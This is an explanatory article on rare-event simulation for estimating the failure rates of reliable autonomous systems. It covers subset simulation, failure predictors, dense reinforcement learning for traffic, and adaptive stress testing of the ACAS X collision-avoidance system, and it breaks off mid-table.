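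*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that pass rates should be neither so small that each level becomes a rare-event problem of its own nor so large that too many levels are needed. If every level uses a fresh batch, the best pass rate under the formula is about a fifth. Compared with that, a rate of one in a hundred triples the total number of runs, and a rate of nine in ten multiplies it by more than six. The usual choice of a tenth needs only about 10% more runs than the best rate.

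Irrelevant disturbances are also much less of a problem for splitting. In the earlier example, a proposal that slightly shifted 400 irrelevant disturbances needed five billion runs. Splitting would still need about 19,000, because those disturbances don't affect whether a changed run stays past the threshold.

Splitting can also copy runs while they are still in progress. In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) simulated two self-driving cars that move into the same lane from opposite sides. They drew six nested ellipses around each car. Whenever the two cars' ellipses touched at the next level, the program saved the situation and continued copies of it with new random disturbances. This method requires a simulator that can save and copy its state, and enough randomness after copying for the copies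 to diverge.

In the most difficult case, splitting gave a collision probability of about 5 in 10 million, whereas plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions and so gave an estimate of zero. In the two cases where plain Monte Carlo produced collisions, the methods agreed to within 10%. When the zone in which one car notices the other grew by a tenth, the collision probability fell by a factor of about 350, a difference that plain Monte Carlo could not have measured.

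### The test of OpenPilot

Splitting has also worked on a commercial product. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system, which had driven more than ten million miles on public roads. They connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and put it on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with five other vehicles. The weather and traffic varied, and each run lasted at most ten seconds.

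A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and extremely close calls. Splitting began with 450 runs, and the whole procedure was repeated seven times. The estimated failure rate was roughly one in 10,000 runs, or one per 1,250 miles, since a ten-second run at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres. The reference value came from 160,000 plain runs, which at this rate would contain only about 16 failures, so it is itself uncertain by about 25%.

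At this threshold, splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain Monte Carlo did better for events more common than one in 1,000, as expected, because splitting uses its runs to climb through levels. The team then trained a generative model on the failures splitting had found and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 compared with plain Monte Carlo, even after they gave plain Monte Carlo extra runs to match the computation used for splitting. The combination makes sense, but it brings back the importance weights, and the proposal may miss any kind of failure that splitting did not find.

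The failures fell into four groups, defined by the weather (bright sun or rain) and by whether the vehicles' speeds were similar or very different. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. But the planning software made poor use of that uncertainty. The estimated position had shifted forward, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed this failure. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to help detect vehicles, so a real car might have avoided some of the crashes.

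### Scores that give no direction, or the wrong one

Both methods need a score that gets worse as a run approaches failure. If the score records only whether a run failed, nearly all runs tie at zero, and the choice of the "most dangerous tenth" is effectively random.

A score can be partly flat in the same way. Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, tested an adaptive cruise control against cars that cut in from the next lane. They used a statistical model with 15 variables, fitted to 12,443 recorded cut-ins. Their score included the share of the car's braking power it would have needed to avoid a collision. Only about 6% of randomly drawn cut-ins gave a meaningful value, so they doubled the first batch to 20,000 runs and continued from the most dangerous 5%.

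A score based on braking also cannot distinguish a scrape from a fatal crash once the car has hit something. The team therefore capped the braking term at 1 and added the collision speed, so that the search could continue from collisions towards severe ones. A single search then gave estimates for both serious and critical injuries. These were comparable to the estimates from 193 million plain runs, but required less than a thousandth as many runs. To make this comparison possible, the team had limited the car's sensing range to 30 metres. Without that limit, it would have needed billions of plain runs.

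Sometimes there is no natural score for how close a system came to failing. An image classifier, for example, either names the digit in a picture correctly or doesn't. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a score instead. They train a network to turn each input into a list of numbers, arranged so that known failures lie apart from normal cases, and measure how close a new input comes to the failures. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the average error of the estimated failure rate was 400 to 500 times smaller than with ordinary subset simulation, even though they had tuned the ordinary version too.

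But this requires a collection of known failures, which the tester of a very reliable agent lacks. The team also chose among candidate scores for MNIST by comparing them with a large plain Monte Carlo test. They prove that, with 95% confidence, the true failure rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate, even if the tester stops early. This limits how far the estimate can exceed the true rate, but someone worried about declaring an unsafe agent safe needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below it.

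A score can also lead the search to the wrong failures. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car and ended each run at the first contact. A sideswipe brings another vehicle closer to the centre than a front or rear collision does, so it gets a lower time to collision. With a very strict threshold, the runs counted as dangerous therefore included many sideswipes and may have left out some head-on crashes. Because the score was part of the definition of failure, the estimated rate was for a slightly different set of events than crashes.

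The score may also give no warning of one kind of failure. Suppose the toy agent also fails whenever a second standard normal disturbance, Y, exceeds 4, and the danger score is X until that happens. These failures are as common as the others, but the score doesn't rise as Y nears 4, so the search is no better at finding them than plain Monte Carlo. In 19,000 runs, the tester should expect to see 0.6 of them. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that a single score biases the search and suggest using several scores or drawing the score at random.

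### Several failure modes and many disturbances

Separate failure modes can stall a search even when the score covers all of them. Suppose the toy agent fails both above 4 and below −4, and the score is the distance of X from zero. The most dangerous tenth of the runs then lies equally on both sides, so its average is zero. A cross-entropy search that uses a single normal distribution with fixed spread therefore stays centred on zero and never moves towards either failure region.

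Splitting does better at first, because half of the survivors are on each side. But at the higher levels a small change can't move a run from 3.5 to −3.5, and any run that lands in between doesn't meet the threshold. The balance between the two sides then depends largely on which runs survived the early levels, and in a small batch one side may lose all its runs by chance. Norden and colleagues likewise note that splitting can discover only as many failure modes as its number of runs and its restart procedure allow.

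The usual remedy is to use several proposals at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines the rising thresholds of subset simulation with several normal distributions, each repeatedly refitted to the dangerous runs nearest to it. On one test problem, with four separate failure regions and a failure rate of 0.000064, this method found all four regions, while a cross-entropy method with four distributions covered only two. Its estimates varied by about 5% from one test to the next, compared with 45% for the cross-entropy method. With fewer than four distributions, however, it converged on the most likely failures, so the tester still has to guess how many failure regions there might be.

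Gao and Karniadakis make this guess less important by starting with 20 distributions and removing the redundant ones during the search. They also mix in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does, so some runs land far beyond the region the search is exploring. This distribution's share of the mixture shrinks each round.

All of this is harder when there are many disturbances. Nearly all draws from a normal distribution with hundreds of dimensions lie at about the same distance from the centre, and Gao and Karniadakis name this as a cause of instability in the cross-entropy method. Helal and Elvira's last test problem shows how large the errors can get. The agent fails when the sum of many standard normal disturbances, scaled to keep its spread the same, exceeds 3.5, so the failure rate is 0.000233 however many disturbances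 there are.

| Method | Estimate with 20 disturbances | Estimate with 80 disturbances | Variation between tests with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation with a single importance-sampling proposal | 0.000572 | 0.0000000000056 | 50% |
| Rival cross-entropy method | 0.000226 | 0.000483 | 62% |
| Helal and Elvira's method | 0.000230 | 0.000213 | 6.5% |

With 80 disturbances, the estimates from the method in the top row are too low by a factor of about 40 million, although they vary by only half of their average. This method replaces the usual restarts in subset simulation with importance sampling, so its error is not evidence against subset simulation itself. We also can't infer much from these formulas about how the winning method would do on a car or a robot, where a single run may take minutes and the shape of the failure region is unknown.

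Industry has taken up some of these methods despite the difficulties. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing driving systems to 21 practitioners at a large car company. Sixteen of the papers were about generating critical scenarios, and one of those used subset simulation to estimate a failure probability. The practitioners said they already used subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo in their own testing. They said the main limitation was the number of dimensions, since even simple traffic scenes need many parameters. When discussing another search method, they also said that many of their scenarios were still recordings of real drives, which their tools could not freely modify. This is a more basic obstacle, because a search of this kind has to change a run and simulate it again.

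## Can a learned model predict where a reliable agent will fail?

Staged searches need a danger score that rises as the agent approaches failure. Without one, a tester could try to learn which conditions are dangerous by training a classifier on failed and successful runs, but a reliable agent produces almost no failed runs. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead used training records from earlier versions of their agents, which had failed often. They trained a *failure predictor* on these records, a function that estimates the chance of failure under given conditions, and used it to choose the conditions for testing the finished agent.

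The toy example shows why this could work. Suppose an early version of the agent fails whenever X exceeds 2, a later version whenever X exceeds 3, and the finished agent whenever X exceeds 4. In 100,000 runs, the finished agent fails about three times. The same number of runs split between the two earlier versions gives about 1,200 failures. All of these failures have high values of X, so a predictor trained on them will rate high values as dangerous. It can also learn that the agent fails only at higher values of X as training goes on. The cross-entropy method makes dangerous runs easier to find by lowering the threshold for danger, whereas this approach keeps the threshold fixed and uses a worse agent, so yes-or-no outcomes are enough.

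### From a training record to a failure rate

The method has five steps:

1. For each training run, record the starting condition, the stage of training the agent had reached, and whether the run failed.
2. Train the predictor to estimate the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage.
3. Set the stage to the end of training, so that the predictor gives an estimate ĥ(x) for the finished agent in any starting condition x.
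4. Draw starting conditions from the operating distribution. Accept each one with probability √ĥ(x), and discard the rest without running the agent.
5. Run the agent from the accepted conditions, give each failure its importance weight, and average over all the runs.

Step 4 is called *rejection sampling*. It makes the proposal distribution proportional to the operating distribution times √ĥ(x), so the importance weight is

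w(x) = C / √ĥ(x)

where C is the average of √ĥ(x) over the operating distribution. The tester can calculate C by applying the predictor to a very large number of conditions, which costs little because the agent doesn't have to run. The operating distribution itself has dropped out of the formula. The tester needs to be able to draw from it but doesn't need its probabilities, which importance sampling normally requires.

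A tester who only wants to find a failure can skip the weights, draw a large batch of conditions, and run the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

### Why the square root?

The starting condition often makes a failure more or less likely without determining the outcome. If it did determine the outcome, accepting conditions in proportion to the chance of failure itself would be right.

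Write f(x) for the operating distribution, as before, and h(x) for the true chance that a run from x fails. The failure rate is then

p = ∫ f(x) h(x) dx

The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared contribution of a run. A run from x contributes w(x) with probability h(x) and 0 otherwise, so for a proposal q this average is

∫ q(x) · (f(x)/q(x))² · h(x) dx = ∫ f(x)² h(x) / q(x) dx

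The best proposal makes this as small as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because q adds up to 1,

(∫ f(x) √h(x) dx)² ≤ ∫ f(x)² h(x) / q(x) dx

The left side does not depend on q, and the two sides are equal only when q(x) is proportional to f(x)√h(x), which is the square-root rule. If every h(x) is 0 or 1, then √h(x) = h(x), and the rule gives the ideal proposal for runs with a settled outcome.

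The rule means that if one condition always causes a failure and another does so 1% of the time, the test should oversample the first by 10 to 1 relative to the second, rather than 100 to 1, because most runs of the second will not fail. Suppose the first condition comes up once in 10,000 runs and the second once in 100, so that each contributes 0.0001 to a failure rate of 0.0002. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 500,000 runs for a 10% error. Oversampling by 100 to 1 needs 4,950, and oversampling by 10 to 1 needs 2,900. No other way of choosing the starting conditions needs fewer, because the remaining noise comes from what happens after the start.

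Taking the square root also reduces the effect of prediction errors on the sampling. If the predictor underestimates a condition's chance of failure by a factor of 100, the test undersamples that condition by a factor of only 10.

### What the predictor saved

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and on the humanoid robot that has to stay upright. The table gives the median number of runs each method needed.

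| | Plain Monte Carlo | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 200 times |
| First failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,300 times |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 15 times |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

For the humanoid, the predictor cuts the time to find a first fall from 77 hours of simulation to about a minute and a half. The reduction is much smaller for estimating the failure rate p, even with the loose target of getting within a factor of 3. To find one failure, the predictor only has to be accurate about the conditions it rates as most dangerous. To estimate p, it has to give a reasonable score to every condition that contributes much to the total, including those it rates as fairly safe.

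The predictor may still be good enough for choosing between agents. Plain Monte Carlo had found no falls in 36 of the team's 50 versions of the humanoid. At the rates in the table, estimating all 50 failure rates to within a factor of 3 would take 750,000 runs with the predictor and more than 25 million without it. The humanoid did not become steadily more reliable during training, so a developer cannot simply pick the last version. This uneven progress is also a problem for the method, which uses the stage of training to measure how good the agent was.

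### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

A predictor trained on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent depends on those versions having failed in conditions that are still dangerous for the finished agent. In the best case, the chance of failure is the product of the difficulty of the starting condition and the weakness of the agent, and training reduces only the weakness. The predictor would then overestimate the finished agent's chance of failure by the same factor in every starting condition, and this factor cancels when the tester computes the weights.

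Uesato and colleagues tried the simplest use of the training record, rerunning the finished agent from the conditions where it had failed during training. This did not work, so the predictor's success must come from generalising beyond the recorded failures.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption directly in *DreamTest*. They took three agents' training records and reran the finished agents from most of the recorded conditions. One agent parks a car, one controls a humanoid, and one steers a small car along a track using camera images. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

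| Task | Conditions rerun | Failures that now passed | Passes that now failed | Failure rate after a recorded failure | Failure rate after a recorded pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 62% | 6% |

Old failures help predict new ones, since a condition with a recorded failure was 10 to 90 times as likely to cause one again. But between 30% and 57% of the finished agents' failures were in conditions that an earlier version had passed.

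Some of this switching is chance, because each result comes from a single run. If an agent had not changed, chance would switch about as many conditions in each direction, which is roughly what happened with the humanoid. But the parking simulator gives the same result every time, so its 20 new failures are not due to chance. All three agents still fail in more than 1% of runs, so the table is only indirect evidence about an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs.

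In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained agents for the same three tasks in easier conditions, so that replaying the recorded failures rarely caused new ones. In 100 attempts, replay found an average of 1 failure in parking, 1 for the humanoid and 2 in driving, while a search guided by a predictor found 3, 12 and 10. The parking and driving records contained fewer than 20 usable failures each, so this predictor learned from a danger score, such as how far the car had strayed from the middle of the track. Near misses were still informative when the recorded failures were of little use, but a tester could not have identified near misses without a danger score.

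A more serious problem arises when training removes the old failures and introduces a new one. Suppose weaker versions of a driving agent often failed on icy roads, which make up 1% of starting conditions, and later training eliminated these failures. The finished agent has also learned to drive faster, and it now crashes only on a certain kind of bend that slower versions took safely. This bend comes up once in 100,000 runs and always causes a crash. A predictor that has missed both changes might still put the chance of failure at one half on ice and one in a million everywhere else. Then 88% of the test runs take place on ice, where the agent no longer fails. The crash on the bend occurs about once in 800,000 runs, compared with once in 100,000 under plain Monte Carlo. A search that runs only the highest-scoring conditions would never find it.

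Uesato and colleagues stress that their estimates remain unbiased. This also holds here if the predictor never gives a score of exactly zero, but nearly every test of practical length would still give an estimated failure rate of zero. A better safeguard is to draw half of the runs from the operating distribution, as in the defensive mixture. The crash on the bend then appears at least half as often as in plain testing, so a bad predictor can at most double the average number of runs needed to find it.

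### Better predictors

Later work has mostly tried to find more failures rather than estimate the failure rate. Biagiola and Tonella compared methods on agents trained in the original conditions. The method used by Uesato's team, which draws many conditions and runs the highest-scoring one, found 13, 1 and 5 failures per 100 attempts in the three tasks. Biagiola and Tonella's own program, Indago, starts from the conditions of a recorded failure and keeps changing them to raise the predicted chance of failure. Its most productive setting found 27, 4 and 42. After some further training, the agents could handle the conditions in which they had failed, which suggests that the failures came from real weaknesses in the agents rather than from impossible tasks.

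Xu and colleagues use the parts of the training record that the earlier predictors ignored. Their program, DreamTest, learns from every step of each recorded run how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. The resulting *world model* lets the program simulate runs from conditions that nobody has tried. With 50 real runs per method, the best versions of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, compared with 11.2 for the best rival predictor. The averages were 21.5 and 17.6 for the humanoid, and 12.2 and 6.8 in driving. Random testing found an average of fewer than one in both parking and driving.

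More accurate predictions did not always help the search find new failures. In one driving experiment, the search started from recorded failures and almost 37 of its 50 runs failed, but 33 of those were exact repeats of the recorded ones. The predictor had correctly identified a dangerous kind of road, and the search tested only roads of that kind. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses this with a search for conditions that are likely to cause failures and also differ from each other.

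Neither Indago nor DreamTest estimates a failure rate. Xu's team deliberately overrepresented failures when training the model, so they use its scores only to rank conditions. The scores could still guide importance sampling, because inaccurate scores make the estimate noisier without biasing it. Nobody in this line of work appears to have tried importance sampling on an agent as reliable as the 2018 humanoid.

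*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) also addresses the shortage of failures, using a monitor that learns without any examples of them. The monitor can detect a failure and raise an alarm while a robot is working, but it doesn't identify which conditions a tester should try.

### Altering traffic only when it matters

This kind of failure predictor is used only to select how a run starts, and the rest of the run is random. On a road, much of the danger comes later, from what other drivers do. A test could make those drivers more aggressive throughout the run, but multiplying the importance weights from hundreds of time steps would make the estimate too noisy to be useful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues showed how to train a test to interfere only at critical moments.

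The researchers began with models of human drivers based on recorded traffic. Every tenth of a second, these models give each surrounding car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side. A separate formula estimates whether a crash is possible within about the next second. Usually no crash is possible, so all the cars behave naturally and the weight stays the same for that step.

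At a critical moment, the formula picks the most dangerous car and a hostile manoeuvre for it, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability that the car carries it out. Suppose a human driver would cut in one time in 1,000 and the network raises this to one in two. The step multiplies the weight by 0.002 if the car cuts in and by about 2 if it doesn't. A run contains few such steps, so the weights stay manageable.

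The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward taken directly from the variance formula:

reward = −I(x) · w_π(x) · w_b(x)

Here w_π is the run's importance weight under the network's current proposal, q_π, and w_b is its weight under the fixed proposal that generates the training runs. The average of I·w_π·w_b over those runs equals ∫ I(x) f(x)²/q_π(x) dx. This integral is the mean square that determines the variance of the estimate, so maximising the reward minimises the variance.

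Crashes are so rare that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns almost nothing from this reward. The team therefore deleted the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones, which is what "dense" refers to. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

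The fixed proposal, which makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability of 1% at critical moments, also mattered. When the team instead generated the training runs from the network's own proposal, crashes became more common during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The reward penalises only the crashes that occur in training, so the network could score better by steering the runs away from the crashes with the largest weights. A badly chosen proposal can produce the same hidden underestimate, but here training would push the network towards it.

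### How much faster, and compared with what?

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 6.3 million 400-metre runs in natural traffic, and once in 310 in the altered traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, took 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. The reduction was between 940-fold and 2,300-fold across seven highway set-ups, with runs of up to 25 kilometres, and about 2,400-fold at a busy German roundabout.

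These figures count only the test runs, not the training of the network, which used 500 processor cores. But a developer may not have to repeat the training for every version of a car. The same network tested a second driving system about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic would have, with no retraining.

Feng and colleagues also compared their results with 234 million runs in natural traffic. The two crash rates agreed, but a sample of that size contains only about 37 crashes, too few to detect an error of 10% or 20%. The comparison is even weaker for individual types of crash.

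The method could also miss some failures. If a crash develops from a moment that the formula classifies as uncritical, the network does not make it more likely, so it is about as rare in the test as on the road. At critical moments, the network can set the probability of the hostile manoeuvre as high as 99.9%. If the car under test handles that manoeuvre but crashes when the other driver does something ordinary, the crash will hardly ever appear in the test, and when it does, its weight may be multiplied by about 1,000.

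The team then tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, a four-kilometre highway loop and Mcity, a mock town. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. All the other cars existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio, so a "crash" did no damage. The crash-rate estimate reached the 30% precision target after 156 tests on the highway and 117 in the town. With natural traffic, this would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests.

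That is a factor of more than 100,000, and it accounts for the upper end of the paper's headline claim, "10³ to 10⁵ times faster". It isn't comparable with the simulation results, because the team used simpler driver models for the track experiments. With the realistic models, even the accelerated test would have taken around 10,000 loops of the track. The resulting crash rates therefore describe the car in simplified traffic. The Lincoln also received the other cars' positions by radio, so the tests examined its decisions but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

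This research has continued. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites a 2025 follow-up that uses dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) treats dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can expose failures, and proposes using a map of the risk around the car to guide learning in more detail.

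*Dynasto* (2026) trains a hostile driver by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for collisions that are valid failures of the car under test. To discourage crashes that no car could avoid, *Dynasto* judges validity using safe following distances, calculated from braking rates and reaction times. Feng's team need no such rule, because a crash that depends on very unlikely driving gets a tiny weight and hardly affects the estimate.

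## What does adaptive stress testing find, and does it give a failure rate?

Adaptive stress testing also trains an adversary against the agent, to find the most likely way the agent could fail. Likelihood matters because an adversary without limits can make almost any agent fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. Nobody could avoid that crash, so an engineer learns very little from finding it. The method began with aircraft, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

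### How the reward picks out the most likely failure

The adversary controls the disturbances. At each time step t, it receives the simulator's state s_t and chooses a disturbance x_t, such as a gust of wind or a turn by the other pilot. The simulator advances one step and returns a reward, which Lee and colleagues define as

log p(x_t | s_t) at each step before the end

R_E at the end, if the run is a failure

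−d at the end, if it is not

Here p(x_t | s_t) is the probability density of the disturbance under the operating distribution, R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the *miss distance*, a danger score such as the smallest distance between two aircraft.

Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of these rewards over a run. Adding logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product, so a failed run earns

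log [p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …] + R_E

The product is the density of the whole sequence of disturbances, and every failure gets the same bonus, so the failure with the highest reward is the most likely one.

The bonus must be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than a safe run. Suppose the disturbance in the toy example arrives in four steps, each a standard normal variable, and the agent fails when they add up to more than 8. The sum has a standard deviation of 2, so the failure rate is still 0.0000317. Ignoring a constant shared by every run, each disturbance x adds −x²/2 to the reward. Four pushes of 2 score −8 and a single push of 8 scores −32, so the four small pushes are e²⁴, or 26 billion, times more likely. Four pushes of 1 score only −2, but they miss failure by 4, and subtracting that distance gives a total of −6. Without a bonus, this near miss would score higher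 than the failure at −8, so the bonus must be greater than 2.

The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failures. A tester without such a score can use a large fixed penalty instead, but the search is then much slower. The reward for a failed run does not depend on how severe the failure is. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adds a term for severity, so the search favours failures that are serious as well as likely.

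### Steering a simulator through its random numbers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied ACAS X to Lee's team as a compiled program, and the team could not read or set its internal state. Their solution relies on the simulator's pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the *seed*, into numbers that look random but are always the same for the same seed.

The adversary chooses a seed at each step, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the operating distribution. The simulator returns only the disturbance's probability density, the miss distance, and whether the run has failed. To return to an earlier situation, the adversary restarts the run and replays the seeds that led there.

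The search itself uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of seed sequences. In each run, the program follows the tree from the start, and at every situation s it takes the seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x))

Q(s, x) is the average reward that followed when earlier runs used seed x in situation s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, x) is the number of those visits that used x, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds that the program has rarely tried in s. At the edge of the tree, the program completes the run with random seeds.

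It also adds new seeds to each situation as the visits build up. With the settings for ACAS X, the first step has about 320 seeds after 2,000 runs. Neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances, so the program can only draw more gusts and keep the useful ones, rather than make a promising gust slightly stronger.

When the simulator's state is available, a neural network can set the disturbances directly. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, using a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The network found likelier collisions than tree search did, in fewer simulator steps. But the car was easy to make crash because, as the team acknowledges, it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

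### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee's team tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. They drew 100 starting situations for two aircraft from a model based on radar data and searched each one with 2,000 runs of up to 50 seconds. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when ACAS X had given no advice. When it gave advice, the pilots followed its vertical instructions exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and usually three for later ones.

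The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 situations. With three aircraft heading for the same point, it found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 situations. Plain Monte Carlo found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

The 18% is the success rate of the search, and we can infer little from it about how often ACAS X fails. Ordinary simulation of one large set of encounters produced about two near collisions per 10,000. It is also hard to tell whether the other 82 searches failed because a near collision was impossible from their starting positions or because they missed one.

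Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the first pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot flew against the advice before complying, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly headed for another as they were about to pass. The team considers such sudden manoeuvres even rarer than the pilot model implies, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of each other. ACAS X could guard against them by intervening sooner, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

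The three-aircraft searches found a fault in the design of ACAS X. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that settle which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In several of the near collisions, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X then gave all three the same vertical rate to follow, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without any knowledge of how the software worked.

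### Where the new system fails and the old one does not

ACAS X was meant to replace an older system, TCAS. A new system that is better on average can still do worse in some encounters, and *differential adaptive stress testing* searches for those encounters. It runs two simulations with the same seeds, one for each system. The adversary receives the bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one fails. The miss distances also enter the reward with opposite signs, so the search pushes the aircraft together under the new system and keeps them apart under the old one. The reward also includes the log-probabilities of both runs.

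Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in this way and kept the ten best runs from each, or 27,000 in total. In 28 of them, ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. When they swapped the roles of the two systems, the search found 39 near collisions for TCAS. The team notes that this agrees with ordinary simulations, which also show that ACAS X is safer.

The comparison is a weak measure of relative safety. The ten best runs from one search are likely to be similar, and the 28 near collisions came from only 10 encounters, while the 39 came from 22. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. The counts also don't account for how often each encounter happens in real flight.

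The individual runs are more useful. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS to alert pilots, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one run, it told the pilots to climb or descend just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed its advice. Because the pilots responded late each time, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times and nearly collided on the third. These results contributed to the safety case for certifying ACAS X, which the US standards body RTCA accepted in 2018 as the successor to TCAS.

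### The same failure 25 times

A search for the most likely failure tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, set up a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians and searched for 25 failures. In all 25, the lead car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to the car. The failure predicate included any approach closer than half a metre, so these runs counted as failures even though the car could not have prevented them.

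The team tried two changes to the reward, in separate experiments. The first gives a failure a larger bonus the further the paths of its cars and pedestrians are from those in failures already found. With the same number of search iterations, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed too closely. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also obtained more varied failures by adding to the reward. Because an unusual failure can now earn more than a likely one, the search no longer looks purely for the most likely failure.

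The second change counts a collision as a failure only if the car was to blame, meaning that it broke the rules of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* for more than a chosen share of the run. These driving rules define a safe distance based on speeds, reaction times and braking limits, and specify how each road user must respond when the distance becomes unsafe.

The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the original reward, but it behaved improperly in all of those found with the new one, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one run, sensor errors kept the car from stopping when a pedestrian walked out in front of it, which is a failure an engineer can do something about. But whether the car's behavior counts as improper depends on the numbers in the rules, and the team warns industrial users to choose those numbers with care.

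### Generating failures in their natural proportions

Researchers call this tendency to repeat one kind of failure *mode collapse*. It happens because the adversary is trained only to maximise its reward. If the toy agent fails both above 4 and below −4, an adversary that always pushes upwards already earns the highest possible reward and gains nothing by learning to push downwards. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, point out that changing the learning algorithm will not solve this, because with enough training the best runs from any algorithm will all be slight variations on the optimum.

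Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, therefore replaced the goal. Their method tries to produce all kinds of failure, each as often as it would occur among real failures. It uses a *diffusion model*, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to remove noise from examples a little at a time, and can then turn pure noise into new examples. Here, the examples are sequences of disturbances, each labelled with its danger score. The training has four steps:

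1. Draw runs from the operating distribution and train the model on them.
2. Ask the model for disturbances with danger scores between a temporary threshold and the failure threshold, and simulate them to get their true scores.
3. Move the temporary threshold to the level that the most dangerous 30% or 50% of the new runs reach.
4. Retrain the model on the dangerous runs collected so far, and repeat from step 2 until the temporary threshold reaches the failure threshold.

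The rising threshold comes from the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent much more complicated distributions than a normal distribution can.

To check the results, the team collected 1,000 failures of each test system by plain Monte Carlo. For a simulated lunar lander that fails once in 1.8 million runs, this took two billion runs, or 520 days on a single processor core. They measured *coverage*, the share of these failures that had at least one generated failure close by. The table also includes an emergency autopilot that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground.

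| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 disturbances | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
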